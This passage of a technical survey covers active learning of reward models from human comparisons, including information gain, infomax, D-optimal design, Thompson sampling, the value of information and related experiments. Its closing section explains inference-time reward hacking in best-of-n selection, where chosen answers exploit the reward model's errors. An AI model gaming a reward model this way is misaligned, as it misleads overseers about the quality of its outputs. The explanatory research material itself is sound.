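Houlsby and colleagues note that the rule works for some other problems. If measurements are ordinary numbers with the same amount of noise everywhere, the second term is constant, so dropping it changes nothing. In a comparison, however, the noise depends on the reward difference and is largest for ties.

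### Volume removal and identical options

Researchers in robotics used a different rule for several years, called volume removal. Before anyone rescales it to integrate to 1, the prior times the likelihood of an answer has a total equal to the predicted probability of that answer. Volume removal picks the question for which this total is expected to fall the most. For two options, the expected fall is

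p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

This depends only on p̄ and peaks at p̄ = 0.5, so with two options, volume removal ranks questions in the same order as predictive entropy.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options always attains the highest possible score under volume removal, for any number of options, even though its answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice because the search usually stops at a local optimum, which may be a useful question. Even when the options differ, they can be too similar for a person to judge. If a robot's best speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal might select a question comparing 4.9 with 5.1.

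Information gain gives identical options a score of zero, the lowest possible. Its second term subtracts the uncertainty that the person would have about the answer even with fixed tastes, so the score favours questions that people can answer confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. They drew 100 random sets of true reward weights and used each rule to choose from 500,000 candidate questions. Information gain learned the weights faster on every task, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. It still did better when users could also answer "about equal", an option that stops identical pairs from being optimal for volume removal.

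They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot, which had to reach for something among obstacles. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal more often produced options that participants couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant in both simulations. At the end, participants in the simulations saw the best behaviour under each learned reward function and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

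This is good evidence against volume removal, and by extension against predictive entropy for pairs. But the study is small, and its reward functions had only a few weights. Zhou and Biyik later tested three rules with neural reward models, and information gain was the only one that matched or beat random choice for all five of their posterior approximations.

Bıyık and colleagues also proposed stopping when every candidate question's information gain is less than the penalty for asking it. They prove that this rule is optimal, but the proof assumes a list of questions fixed in advance. If the second question can depend on the first answer, two questions can be worth asking together even when neither is worth asking alone, so the rule may stop too early.

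### Infomax and optimal design

Dwaracherla and colleagues use the variance of the choice probabilities p₁, …, p_M across the posterior samples. They call this rule infomax, although papers don't use that name consistently. Asghari and colleagues apply the same rule with 100 ensemble members in large-scale training.

Volume removal scores the total variance of an answer, p̄(1 − p̄), while infomax scores only the epistemic part, which is the variance of pₘ. Infomax therefore gives zero to the poems and to identical options, and 0.2025 to the news summaries.

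Optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses comparisons using the Hessian H of the Laplace approximation. Its most common form here, D-optimality, picks comparisons that maximize the determinant of H, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. Let x be the difference between two outputs' features, p the fitted chance that the first output wins, and w = p(1 − p). The posterior variance of the reward difference is v = xᵀH⁻¹x, and adding the comparison multiplies the determinant of H by 1 + wv. The entropy of a normal distribution depends on the logarithm of this determinant, so the comparison reduces the entropy of the approximate posterior by ½ log₂(1 + wv) bits.

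The rules differ in how they weight w and v, and some ignore one of them. The factor w is largest when the two outputs are about equally likely to be preferred, and v is largest where the data constrain the reward difference least. The table gives approximate scores for small v, omitting constant factors.

| Rule | Exact score for a pair | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | h(p̄) | increases with w, ignores v |
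| Volume removal | 2p̄(1 − p̄) | w |
| Infomax | variance of pₘ | w²v |
| Information gain | h(p̄) minus the average of h(pₘ) | wv |
| D-optimal design | ½ log₂(1 + wv) | wv |
| Largest uncertainty in the reward difference | v | v |

So information gain and D-optimal design nearly agree once the posterior is narrow. Infomax penalizes lopsided pairs more heavily. When the predicted winner has a 95% chance of winning, w is about 5 times smaller than for a tie, which lowers the pair's information gain by a factor of 5 but its infomax score by a factor of 28.

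### The four answers again

In the earlier four-answer example, A has a reward of 1, B has 3 or 0, and C and D have 0 and −4 in an unknown order. For C against D, the reward difference is 4 or −4 with equal probability, so C's chance of winning is 0.982 or 0.018. The variance of this chance is 0.482² = 0.232. Its average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the rewards are known, the entropy is 0.13 bits in either case, so the information gain is 0.87 bits.

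If A is compared with B, A's chance of winning is 0.119 if B's reward is 3 (probability ¼) and 0.731 if it is 0 (probability ¾). A's average chance of winning is therefore 0.578, which gives the outcome an entropy of 0.98 bits. If B's reward were known, the outcome's entropy would average ¼ × 0.53 + ¾ × 0.84 = 0.76 bits. The difference, 0.22 bits, is how much information the comparison is expected to give about B's reward.

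| Comparison | Average chance that the first wins | Predictive entropy (bits) | Variance (infomax) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C against D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.232 | 0.87 |
| B against C (or D) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.26 |
| A against B | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.070 | 0.22 |
| A against C (or D) | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.017 | 0.13 |

Infomax ranks A against B second, ahead of B against C. Information gain reverses their order because it penalises B against C less for being lopsided.

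D-optimal design also ranks the comparison of C against D first. If we treat the posterior as normal with the same means and variances, the formula for the information gained from this comparison gives ½ log₂(1 + 0.25 × 16) = 1.16 bits. An answer with two possible values can't carry more than 1 bit, so the formula isn't reliable when the posterior is this wide.

Every rule in the table therefore chooses C against D. This comparison reveals the most about the reward function, as intended, but it doesn't help decide what to show the user because neither can be better than A. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out this limitation of infomax, which can use comparisons to refine the score of an answer that earlier feedback has shown to be poor.

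In Katz and colleagues' driving simulator, one question selected for information gain gave people a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another vehicle and a car that left the road and drove backwards. The answer would have shown how much a driver minds crashing relative to leaving the lane, but no driver wants to do either. Katz and colleagues switched to comparing paths that were each optimal under some plausible reward function.

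### Choosing many comparisons at once

Annotation teams work in parallel, and retraining a reward model after every answer is slow, so developers usually choose comparisons in batches. If they simply take the pairs with the highest individual scores, those pairs may all reveal the same thing about the reward.

Suppose we can send two comparisons at once in the four-answer example. Sending C against D to two annotators gives a joint information gain of 0.96 bits, rather than 2 × 0.87 = 1.74 bits, because the first annotator's choice nearly always settles which of the two is better. The second copy adds 0.09 bits, less than the 0.22 bits from comparing A with B.

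The same calculation works in principle for larger batches, with the joint entropy of all the answers replacing H(y). But k comparisons have 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, and there are too many possible batches to score them all. BatchBALD uses joint entropy to build the batch one comparison at a time, but it is still slow for large batches.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, use a cheaper remedy called BAL-PM. It scores each candidate by its individual information gain plus a bonus for choosing prompts unlike those already chosen:

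score = information gain + b × e(x),

where x is the prompt, represented by the language model's features, and b is a constant. The bonus estimates how much the prompt would add to the entropy of the set of chosen prompts, which is larger when the set is more spread out:

e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/k.

D(x) is twice the distance from x to a neighbour of fixed rank, such as the third nearest, among all prompts, labelled or not, so it is large where prompts are sparse. n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts within D(x)/2 of x, k is the number of features, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Including the unlabelled prompts matters early on, when too few prompts have been chosen to show which regions are crowded.

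The program computes the information gains once per batch. After each pick it updates only the counts n(x), so a second prompt from the same neighbourhood gets a smaller bonus. The posterior comes from an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and the program computes the language model's features in advance.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The pool had about 93,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 distinct prompts. After each batch, they retrained the ensemble and measured how well it predicted choices on two test sets, one of Reddit summaries and one of news summaries.

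| Test set | Labels saved by BAL-PM compared with random choice | Information gain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 33% | no better than random |
| News articles | 68% | better than random, but worse than BAL-PM as data accumulated |

These 2024 results came from a 7-billion-parameter language model. With models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, the saving on Reddit posts was still 31% to 33%, and information gain alone still didn't help. BAL-PM also beat three methods that avoid duplicates by choosing pairs at random with probabilities based on their information gain.

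Redundancy seems to explain much of the failure of plain information gain. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, compared with nearly all of BAL-PM's for most of the training. The dataset may inflate the benefit of avoiding repetition, because it averages between six and seven comparisons per prompt and so offers many chances to pick the same prompt again. The benefit would probably be smaller if each prompt appeared only once, although similar prompts could still cause redundancy.

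BAL-PM also depends on sensible features. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts would earn a large bonus if the language model scattered them across its feature space. They tested only how well the method predicted human choices, and didn't train a language model on the resulting rewards.

### Active Reward Modeling

D-optimal design accounts for overlap between comparisons in a batch, because the determinant of H depends on the whole set. If several pairs differ in the same direction, the first one raises the determinant a lot and the others raise it less. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), first released as *Reviving The Classics*, applied this idea to language-model comparisons.

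Their reward model is a small network that takes a language model's features as input. To choose comparisons, they treat the network's last hidden layer as fixed features and compute the Hessian for the final weights, as in a last-layer Laplace approximation. They retrain the whole network after each batch. One version of the selection rule counts only the information from the new batch, and a "past-aware" version adds the information from all earlier comparisons.

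Finding the best batch exactly is intractable, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They start from the determinant for the entire pool of candidates, calculate how fast it would fall as each pair's weight decreased, and keep the pairs for which it would fall fastest. This is quick, but it protects less against redundancy, because two identical pairs get identical scores and the program can choose both.

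The experiments compared eight selection methods, including predictive entropy, BatchBALD and choosing the pair with the largest predicted reward difference. They covered three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model provided the preference labels. At each step, the methods selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates. Shen and colleagues then checked how well the trained model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked answer was.

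Both versions of D-optimal design did best across the models and datasets, and varied less between runs than the other methods. Smaller batches helped them further, as one would expect if large batches contain some redundancy. Batch size had no clear effect on the other methods.

BatchBALD performed poorly even though it and past-aware D-optimality have nearly the same objective. With a normal posterior, minimising entropy and maximising the determinant are equivalent. Shen and colleagues suggest that the last-layer approach is more robust because it fits the earlier layers instead of placing a prior on them. If so, the quality of the posterior approximation mattered more than the choice between these two rules.

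Letting annotators compare answers to different prompts improved efficiency for every method and helped predictive entropy the most. A simulated annotator can make these comparisons easily because it scores each answer separately. The experiments didn't test whether people can reliably say that a recipe is better than a piece of code.

### Concentrating on the uncertain rankings

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard designs pursue the wrong goal. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that correctly predicts the better output for every pair in a given set, so only the sign of each reward difference matters. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule that chooses the pair with the widest interval would ask about the first, even though its sign is already clear. The second pair's interval is narrower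 but includes zero, so its sign is still uncertain.

Their practical rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − |estimated difference|.

This is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. It is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

For example, suppose d pairs share no features, so each answer is informative about only one pair. All the reward differences are 1 except one, which is a small number ε. A rule based on interval widths spreads its questions almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as d/ε². With Zhao and Jun's rule, the total grows as d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

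They also give a second algorithm with a formal guarantee. It works in rounds, dropping pairs whose signs are clear and concentrating questions on the rest. With high probability, it ends with every sign correct, and the main term in the number of labels is proportional to

ρ* = min over designs of max over pairs of (variance of the difference) / (true difference)².

Here, a design is a way of dividing the labels among the pairs. The guarantee is instance-dependent, so the bound is lower when the set of pairs is easier, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that is reliable on every problem of this kind. Apart from constants and logarithms, ρ* exceeds this lower bound by a factor of at most 1.2 if no true difference is larger than 2, and at most 7 if none is larger than 4.

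The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest so far, because the other terms in the bound are huge. With 15 features and 100 pairs, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives more than three million labels. The algorithm also has to ask every question from its main rounds a second time, because the proof doesn't allow the choice of questions to depend on the answers used for the final fit. Zhao and Jun simulated the same setting with a modified version that uses 75 warm-up labels and reuses all its data. This version established more signs than five alternatives at both reported budgets, about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, but the proof doesn't cover it.

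They tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's human comparisons, training only a linear layer on the features of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 comparisons, reward models trained on the pairs it selected predicted held-out choices better on average than those trained using any of the five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, while choosing the pairs closest to a predicted tie started slowly and nearly caught up. This fits the formula, which favors pairs with wide intervals and small estimated differences.

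The resulting reward models also picked better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models. The advantage was smaller over D-optimal design than over some other rules, and some confidence intervals included zero.

Getting every sign right is a demanding goal, and the guarantee excludes exact ties because no amount of data would resolve them. Near-ties can be resolved, but only with many answers. If two outputs differ in reward by 0.1, annotators pick the better one about 52.5% of the time, so establishing which is better takes roughly 1,500 answers, unless other comparisons help. A system that showed the wrong one would lose only 0.1 in reward.

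## Choosing the comparison that helps find the best output

A developer who only needs to show good outputs doesn't have to learn the whole reward function. In the four-answer example, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and neither C nor D can beat A. Comparing A with B reveals less about the reward function than comparing C with D, but it could change which answer the system shows.

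One way to find comparisons that help identify the best output is to draw posterior samples of the reward model and look at which output each one ranks first. Another is to calculate how much each comparison would improve the final choice.

### Thompson sampling and double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one posterior sample and picks the output that sample scores highest. The probability that it picks an output therefore equals the posterior probability that the output is the best. In the example, it picks A three quarters of the time, B one quarter, and never C or D. As data accumulate, more of the samples give the same output the highest score, so the rule explores less.

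A comparison needs two outputs, so double Thompson sampling draws two samples. Dwaracherla and colleagues use this version for language models:

1. Generate a set of candidate outputs for the prompt.
2. Draw a posterior sample and take the candidate that it scores highest.
3. Draw another posterior sample and take the candidate that it scores highest.
4. If both samples picked the same candidate, repeat step 3. After 30 failed attempts, pick a different candidate at random.
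5. Ask an annotator to compare the two candidates.

Step 4 includes the redraw because comparing an output with itself gives no information. In the four-answer example, two samples give the same answer 62.5% of the time. With the redraw, the rule compares A with B except when it uses the random fallback, about once in 7,500 comparisons.

Each posterior sample has to be used to score all the candidates, because drawing each candidate's reward separately from its own distribution would ignore the correlations between rewards and rank weak candidates first too often.

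If nine of an ensemble's ten members rank the same output first, 30 random draws from the ensemble will find the tenth member's top-ranked output about 96% of the time. If all ten rank the same output first, the rule compares that output with a random candidate.

### Dueling bandits and regret

Double Thompson sampling comes from research on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns from the results. In a dueling bandit problem, it chooses two arms each time and learns only which one won. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) proposed the rule for this setting.

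Their version gives each pair of arms its own win probability, with a Beta posterior based on that pair's wins and losses. It doesn't assume that arms have rewards, so preferences can form a cycle, and there may be no arm that beats all the others. The goal is to find the arm that beats the most others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the arm with the highest reward.

Wu and Liu also use confidence bounds to discard arms that are unlikely to win. For example, suppose arm 1 beats every other arm 50.1% of the time, while arm 2 narrowly loses to arm 1 but always beats the rest. In most posterior samples, arm 2 beats more arms than arm 1 does, so without the bounds the program could keep choosing arm 2 for a long time. In their experiments, however, the bounds seldom discarded any arms.

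They measure performance by cumulative regret, the total loss over all comparisons from not using the best arm. If ζᵢ is the share of other arms that arm i beats and ζ* is the highest such share, comparing arms i and j adds

ζ* − (ζᵢ + ζⱼ)/2

to the regret. This is zero only if both arms are winners. A good algorithm must therefore end up comparing the winner with itself, which Wu and Liu's version allows. That makes sense for a search engine whose users see both results, but paying an annotator to compare an output with itself would be a waste. The redraw changes the algorithm to suit paid annotation. It also appears in top-two Thompson sampling, a bandit method for identifying the best arm.

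Wu and Liu prove that with K arms and T comparisons, expected regret grows no faster than K² log T if no two arms are exactly tied. With a further assumption about ties, the bound improves to K log T + K² log log T when one arm beats all the others, and in most other practical cases. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) notes that regret also grows with the number of winners, because the algorithm breaks ties at random and keeps exploring every winner.

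The guarantee covers a fixed set of arms whose pairs the program can compare many times. It doesn't cover an approximate posterior, a reward model that shares weights between outputs, or the version with the redraw. Near-ties also make the bound very loose. A pair in which one arm wins 52.5% of the time adds more than 3,200 × log T to the first bound.

### The value of information

The value of information of a comparison is the expected improvement in the final choice from seeing its answer. For outputs A and B, it is

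P(A wins) × max E[r(y) | A wins] + P(B wins) × max E[r(y) | B wins] − max E[r(y)],

where each maximum is over all the outputs y that the system could show. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it this way for systems that question users before making a recommendation. Researchers in Bayesian optimization, who search for the best option using few measurements, call the same idea the knowledge gradient.

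In the four-answer example, the calculation for A against B is:

1. B wins 88% of the time if its reward is 3 and 27% of the time if it is 0. Its overall chance of winning is 0.42.
2. If B wins, the probability that its reward is 3 rises from 0.25 to 0.52. Its mean reward becomes 1.57, so the system shows B.
3. If A wins, that probability falls to 0.05 and B's mean reward to 0.15, so the system shows A and gets 1.
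4. The expected reward is 0.42 × 1.57 + 0.58 × 1 = 1.24. Without the comparison it is 1, so the comparison is worth 0.24.

This is about half of the 0.5 that the system would gain from knowing B's reward exactly.

| Comparison | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| C against D | 0.87 | 0 |
| B against C (or D) | 0.26 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| A against C (or D) | 0.13 | 0 |

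Comparing B with C has no value, although it is informative about B. Even if B wins, its mean reward rises to only 0.92, so the system still shows A.

But if B beat C twice, B's mean would reach 1.03 and the system would switch to B. Two comparisons of B with C are therefore worth 0.02 together, while one alone is worth nothing. The formula leaves out this joint value because it values each comparison as if it were the last.

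Planning further ahead quickly becomes impractical. With four outputs, there are six pairs and two possible answers to each, so ten comparisons have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible histories. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* describes the full problem as a sequential decision problem but uses the one-step value instead.

Even the one-step value takes a lot of computation. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs and 9,900 possible answers, and each answer leads to a different posterior, for which the best output has to be found again. Reweighting existing posterior samples avoids refitting the model, but ten ensemble members are too few for this to be accurate. Each answer also changes the estimated rewards of outputs for other prompts, which can improve the choice of output there too. Including that benefit for 1,000 prompts with 100 candidates each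 would mean computing about a billion updated mean rewards to choose one comparison.

A normal posterior makes the updates much easier. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, replace the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution and derive an exact formula. Let d = r(A) − r(B), and let m and v be its mean and variance. If A wins, the mean reward of any output y rises by

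φ(τ)/Φ(τ) × Cov[r(y), d]/√(v + 1), where τ = m/√(v + 1).

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The update is larger for outputs whose rewards are more strongly related to the difference between A's and B's rewards. For example, if A and B are the only outputs and their rewards are independent standard normals, the winner's mean reward rises from 0 to 0.46, so the comparison is worth 0.46. The formula should also work approximately with a last-layer Laplace approximation, which provides the covariances.

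Earlier researchers skipped the update and scored each pair by the expected reward of its better output, E[max(r(A), r(B))]. Wu and Gardner trace this shortcut to *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022). If annotators never made mistakes, the pair with the highest score would also have the highest value of information. In the four-answer example, A against B scores 1.5 and no other pair scores more than 1. *qEUBO* (2023) extends the shortcut to questions with more than two options and proves that it still finds good questions when the answers contain logistic noise.

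Wu and Gardner tested their exact rule on six mathematical functions with two to seven inputs, making 100 comparisons after the initial ones in each of 20 runs. When answers were fairly reliable, it beat random choice, the shortcut and a standard Bayesian optimization rule on all but one function. It was also competitive when answers were noisier. The shortcut did slightly better in a case study with perfectly reliable answers, where the exact rule assumed too much noise and avoided comparing similar options. The test functions are much simpler than a language model's outputs.

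Double Thompson sampling needs none of these calculations, but it doesn't account for how much reward a comparison could gain. Suppose we add a fifth answer, E, whose reward is equally likely to be 0.99 or 1.01, independent of the others. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with E 45% of the time, even though knowing E's reward exactly would raise the expected reward of the answer we choose by only 0.005.

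### Four ways to choose among 100 candidates

In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues tested double Thompson sampling on language-model outputs. For each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses, and a selection rule picked two of them to compare. They tested four rules:

- Passive exploration takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a point estimate and picks each response with probability proportional to e^(reward/temperature). Low temperatures, which strongly favour the highest-scoring responses, worked best.
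- Infomax picks the pair whose choice probability varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling follows the steps above.

The last two used the ensemble of ten small networks described earlier. The choices came from a simulated annotator, a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human comparisons. Its choices were noisy enough that two judgments of the same pair would agree only 62% of the time on average.

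The program collected choices for 32 prompts at a time, then updated its reward model using up to 3,200 of the most recent comparisons. To evaluate the result, Dwaracherla and colleagues used best-of-100 on 2,048 new prompts and calculated how often the simulated annotator would prefer the selected response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. They averaged this win rate over five runs.

Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which finished with the highest win rate. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000. This reduction seemed to grow with the amount of data, but Dwaracherla and colleagues caution that their plots aren't conclusive. All the win rates eventually levelled off, probably because the reward networks were small.

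Part of this saving probably doesn't depend on uncertainty estimates. Best-of-100 depends on ranking the top few responses correctly, and random pairs rarely include two of them. Boltzmann exploration also concentrates on high-scoring responses, so its gap from double Thompson sampling is a better indication of what the ensemble adds. That gap was large, even though Boltzmann exploration was the best point-estimate rule tested. But the two systems used different reward models, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the selection rule.

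Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it wastes comparisons on poor responses, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

They also followed the predictions for one prompt and two responses, the first of which the simulated annotator would choose 57.5% of the time. Both systems wrongly favoured the second response at some point. The ensemble's interval of two standard deviations still included probabilities above 0.5, so double Thompson sampling still treated the ranking as uncertain. After 40,000 comparisons, it favoured the first response, while Boltzmann exploration still favoured the second. This illustrates how uncertainty can help a system correct a mistake, but one prompt doesn't show how often that happens.

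The main limitation is that the language model never changed. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2024 study, updated the language model as well and chose pairs with infomax. An improving language model generates fewer poor responses, so infomax may waste fewer comparisons on them. They didn't report testing double Thompson sampling, so we don't know which rule would have done better.

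### SEA

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also adapts Thompson sampling to a language model that changes during training. Its system, SEA, uses one rule when a company serves real users and another when it pays annotators. Every response to a real user matters, so cumulative regret is the right measure in that case. With annotators, only the final model matters, and showing them poor responses does no harm.

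In both cases, SEA chooses the first response, y, by Thompson sampling. For real users, it chooses the second using another posterior sample, as in double Thompson sampling. For paid annotators, it chooses the response y′ that maximises the variance of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) across the posterior. This is the infomax score with one response fixed. In the four-answer example, this rule also always compares A with B.

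SEA can't search all possible responses, so it takes the best of a set of candidates from the current language model. It then trains that model on the annotators' choices and on extra preference labels from randomly selected ensemble members. The extra labels require no human annotation, and they train the model to propose responses that at least one plausible reward function scores highly.

The experiments used Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A separate reward model served as the annotator and always chose the response it scored higher. SEA beat random selection of response pairs from the current model at all three sizes and with all three training methods tested. It also beat two earlier active methods in the tests with DPO. It needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as random selection to reach the same win rates.

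A version of SEA that kept the language model fixed, as the 2024 experiment did, stopped improving once its reward model had converged. A large part of SEA's advantage therefore comes from updating the language model, although active selection also helped.

Liu and colleagues also compared SEA's two rules with one that picks the pair with the most uncertain reward difference:

| Rule | Quality of responses shown during training | Speed of improvement in the final model |
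|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | best | slowest |
| Thompson sampling with the most uncertain opponent | between the other two | fastest |
| Most uncertain reward difference | worst | between the other two |

The last column seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment, in which double Thompson sampling produced the best final responses. One likely reason is that SEA trains the language model directly on the selected pairs, and Liu and colleagues point out that two similarly good responses produce only a small update. The 2024 system used its pairs only to fit a reward model, so it didn't have this problem. Double reverse Thompson sampling, a later variant, addresses the problem by favouring pairs with a large predicted difference in quality.

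### Combining strong and uncertain opponents

SEA uses one rule or the other for the second response. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, combine two criteria. They choose the first response by Thompson sampling, using a Laplace approximation for the roughly 512 weights of the reward model's last layer. They then score each possible opponent by

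α × (predicted strength) + (1 − α) × (variance of the choice probability),

after putting both quantities on the same scale. With α = 1 the rule favours strong opponents, and with α = 0 it favours uncertain ones.

They trained a reward model based on Pythia-70M, with another reward model as the annotator, and measured how often it predicted held-out choices correctly.

| α | Accuracy after 1,400 comparisons (mean of three runs) | Accuracy after 3,500 comparisons (one run) |
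|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| 0.2 | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| 0.5 | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| 0.8 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every version beat random selection with both amounts of data. Cercola and colleagues conclude that the best α rises as data accumulate and uncertainty falls. The evidence for that is weak, because the larger test was a single run, and accuracy with random pairs fell despite the extra data. They measured accuracy on ordinary pairs, not the quality of the responses that the reward model would select. They acknowledge that they didn't evaluate a fully trained language model or use human annotators.

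### Finding the best policy

The same approach can choose between whole policies, such as ways of controlling a robot or holding a conversation. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an algorithm that draws two posterior samples, each covering the reward and how the environment responds to actions. It computes the best policy for each sample and runs both, and a person then judges which run was better.

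*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to finding one good final policy. The measure of performance is simple regret, the expected shortfall of the final policy, which ignores losses during learning. The algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), starts from an existing set of comparisons and accounts for how consistent and well informed the annotator was. It then repeats the two-sample procedure and returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

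They prove that with S states, M actions, H steps per run and K rounds of comparison, simple regret is at most about √(S²MH³/K), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound would take 400,000 rounds to fall to 1, where the highest possible total reward is 10. Existing comparisons improve the bound through a factor that shrinks exponentially with their number. That factor doesn't depend on the number of states, which seems too optimistic, because a few hundred comparisons can't cover thousands of states.

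The practical version draws approximate posterior samples by refitting the model to a random subset of the comparisons, keeping each new one with probability 0.75 and each existing one with probability 0.6. It also adds random draws from the prior to the penalty. With plenty of data, keeping half the comparisons would give about the right spread, but keeping 75% makes the standard deviation about 40% too small. The method may therefore explore less than exact posterior sampling.

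PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods on two small control problems, although one of those methods didn't receive the existing comparisons. PSPL also achieved higher rewards than Dueling Posterior Sampling when choosing between generated images.

Theory suggests that a system can find the best output without deliberately exploring. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) considers the reward lost in each round by picking the output that the learned reward model ranks first. It proves that with standard greedy RLHF, the expected total loss stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. Here too, the KL penalty keeps the choice of outputs random.

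A fixed limit can still be large, and random choice may take longer to reach it. In the earlier four-answer calculation with η = 1, comparing the greedy policy's answer with one from the reference model pairs A with B in fewer than a quarter of comparisons. Double Thompson sampling pairs them almost every time.

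## Choosing which output to present

Choosing which output to show a user requires a decision rule as well as a posterior. The table applies four common rules to the four-answer example, where B's reward has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1.30.

| Rule | Goal | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Highest posterior mean | the most reward on average | A (1, against 0.75 for B) |
| Highest score under one posterior sample | learning from users while serving them | A three quarters of the time, otherwise B |
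| Mean minus k standard deviations | avoiding outputs whose high score may be an error | A (with k = 1, B scores −0.55) |
| Highest worst case over posterior samples | a guarantee against bad outcomes | A (1, against 0 for B) |

Presenting the single output that scores highest under one posterior sample is Thompson sampling. It lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.94, so it only makes sense if the system records users' reactions and learns from them.

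The other three rules disagree if B's better reward is 5 instead of 3, which gives B a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 2.17. B then has the higher posterior mean, A still has the better worst case, and the penalised mean switches from B to A once k exceeds 0.12. The posterior doesn't determine k, which depends on how much expected reward the developer would give up for safety and how far they distrust the posterior.

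The worst case depends on the number of samples. With a normal posterior, the lowest of five samples is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.5 below. The rule therefore acts like a penalty whose k grows with the number of samples. Small ensembles can also miss rare but terrible rewards. If 1% of the posterior gives an output such a reward, five samples include it only 5% of the time.

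Both cautious rules are sensitive to the additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined. If this constant varies between samples with a standard deviation of 7, the standard deviations of A and B become 7.00 and 7.12, so the penalty is almost the same for both. With the worst-case rule, the sample with the lowest constant usually determines every output's minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) handles this with the same penalty on r(chosen) + r(rejected) that *RewardUQ* uses. Another option is to subtract the reward of a fixed reference answer within each sample, so that the penalty applies to uncertainty about how much better an output is than the reference.

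### Overoptimization in best-of-n

A simple example shows why generating more candidates can make the chosen answer worse. Suppose the true rewards of a language model's answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score is the true reward plus a normally distributed error. Nine in ten answers resemble the training data, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest are unusual, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3.

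The expected true reward is 0.8 times the score for a familiar answer, but 0.1 times the score for an unusual one. Best-of-n doesn't account for this difference. The table compares best-of-n with selecting the answer that has the highest expected true reward.

| Candidates | Score of the best-of-n answer | Its true reward | True reward when selecting by expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
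| 100 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.9 |

With 1,000 candidates, the best-of-n answer is almost always an unusual one with a large error in its estimated reward. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

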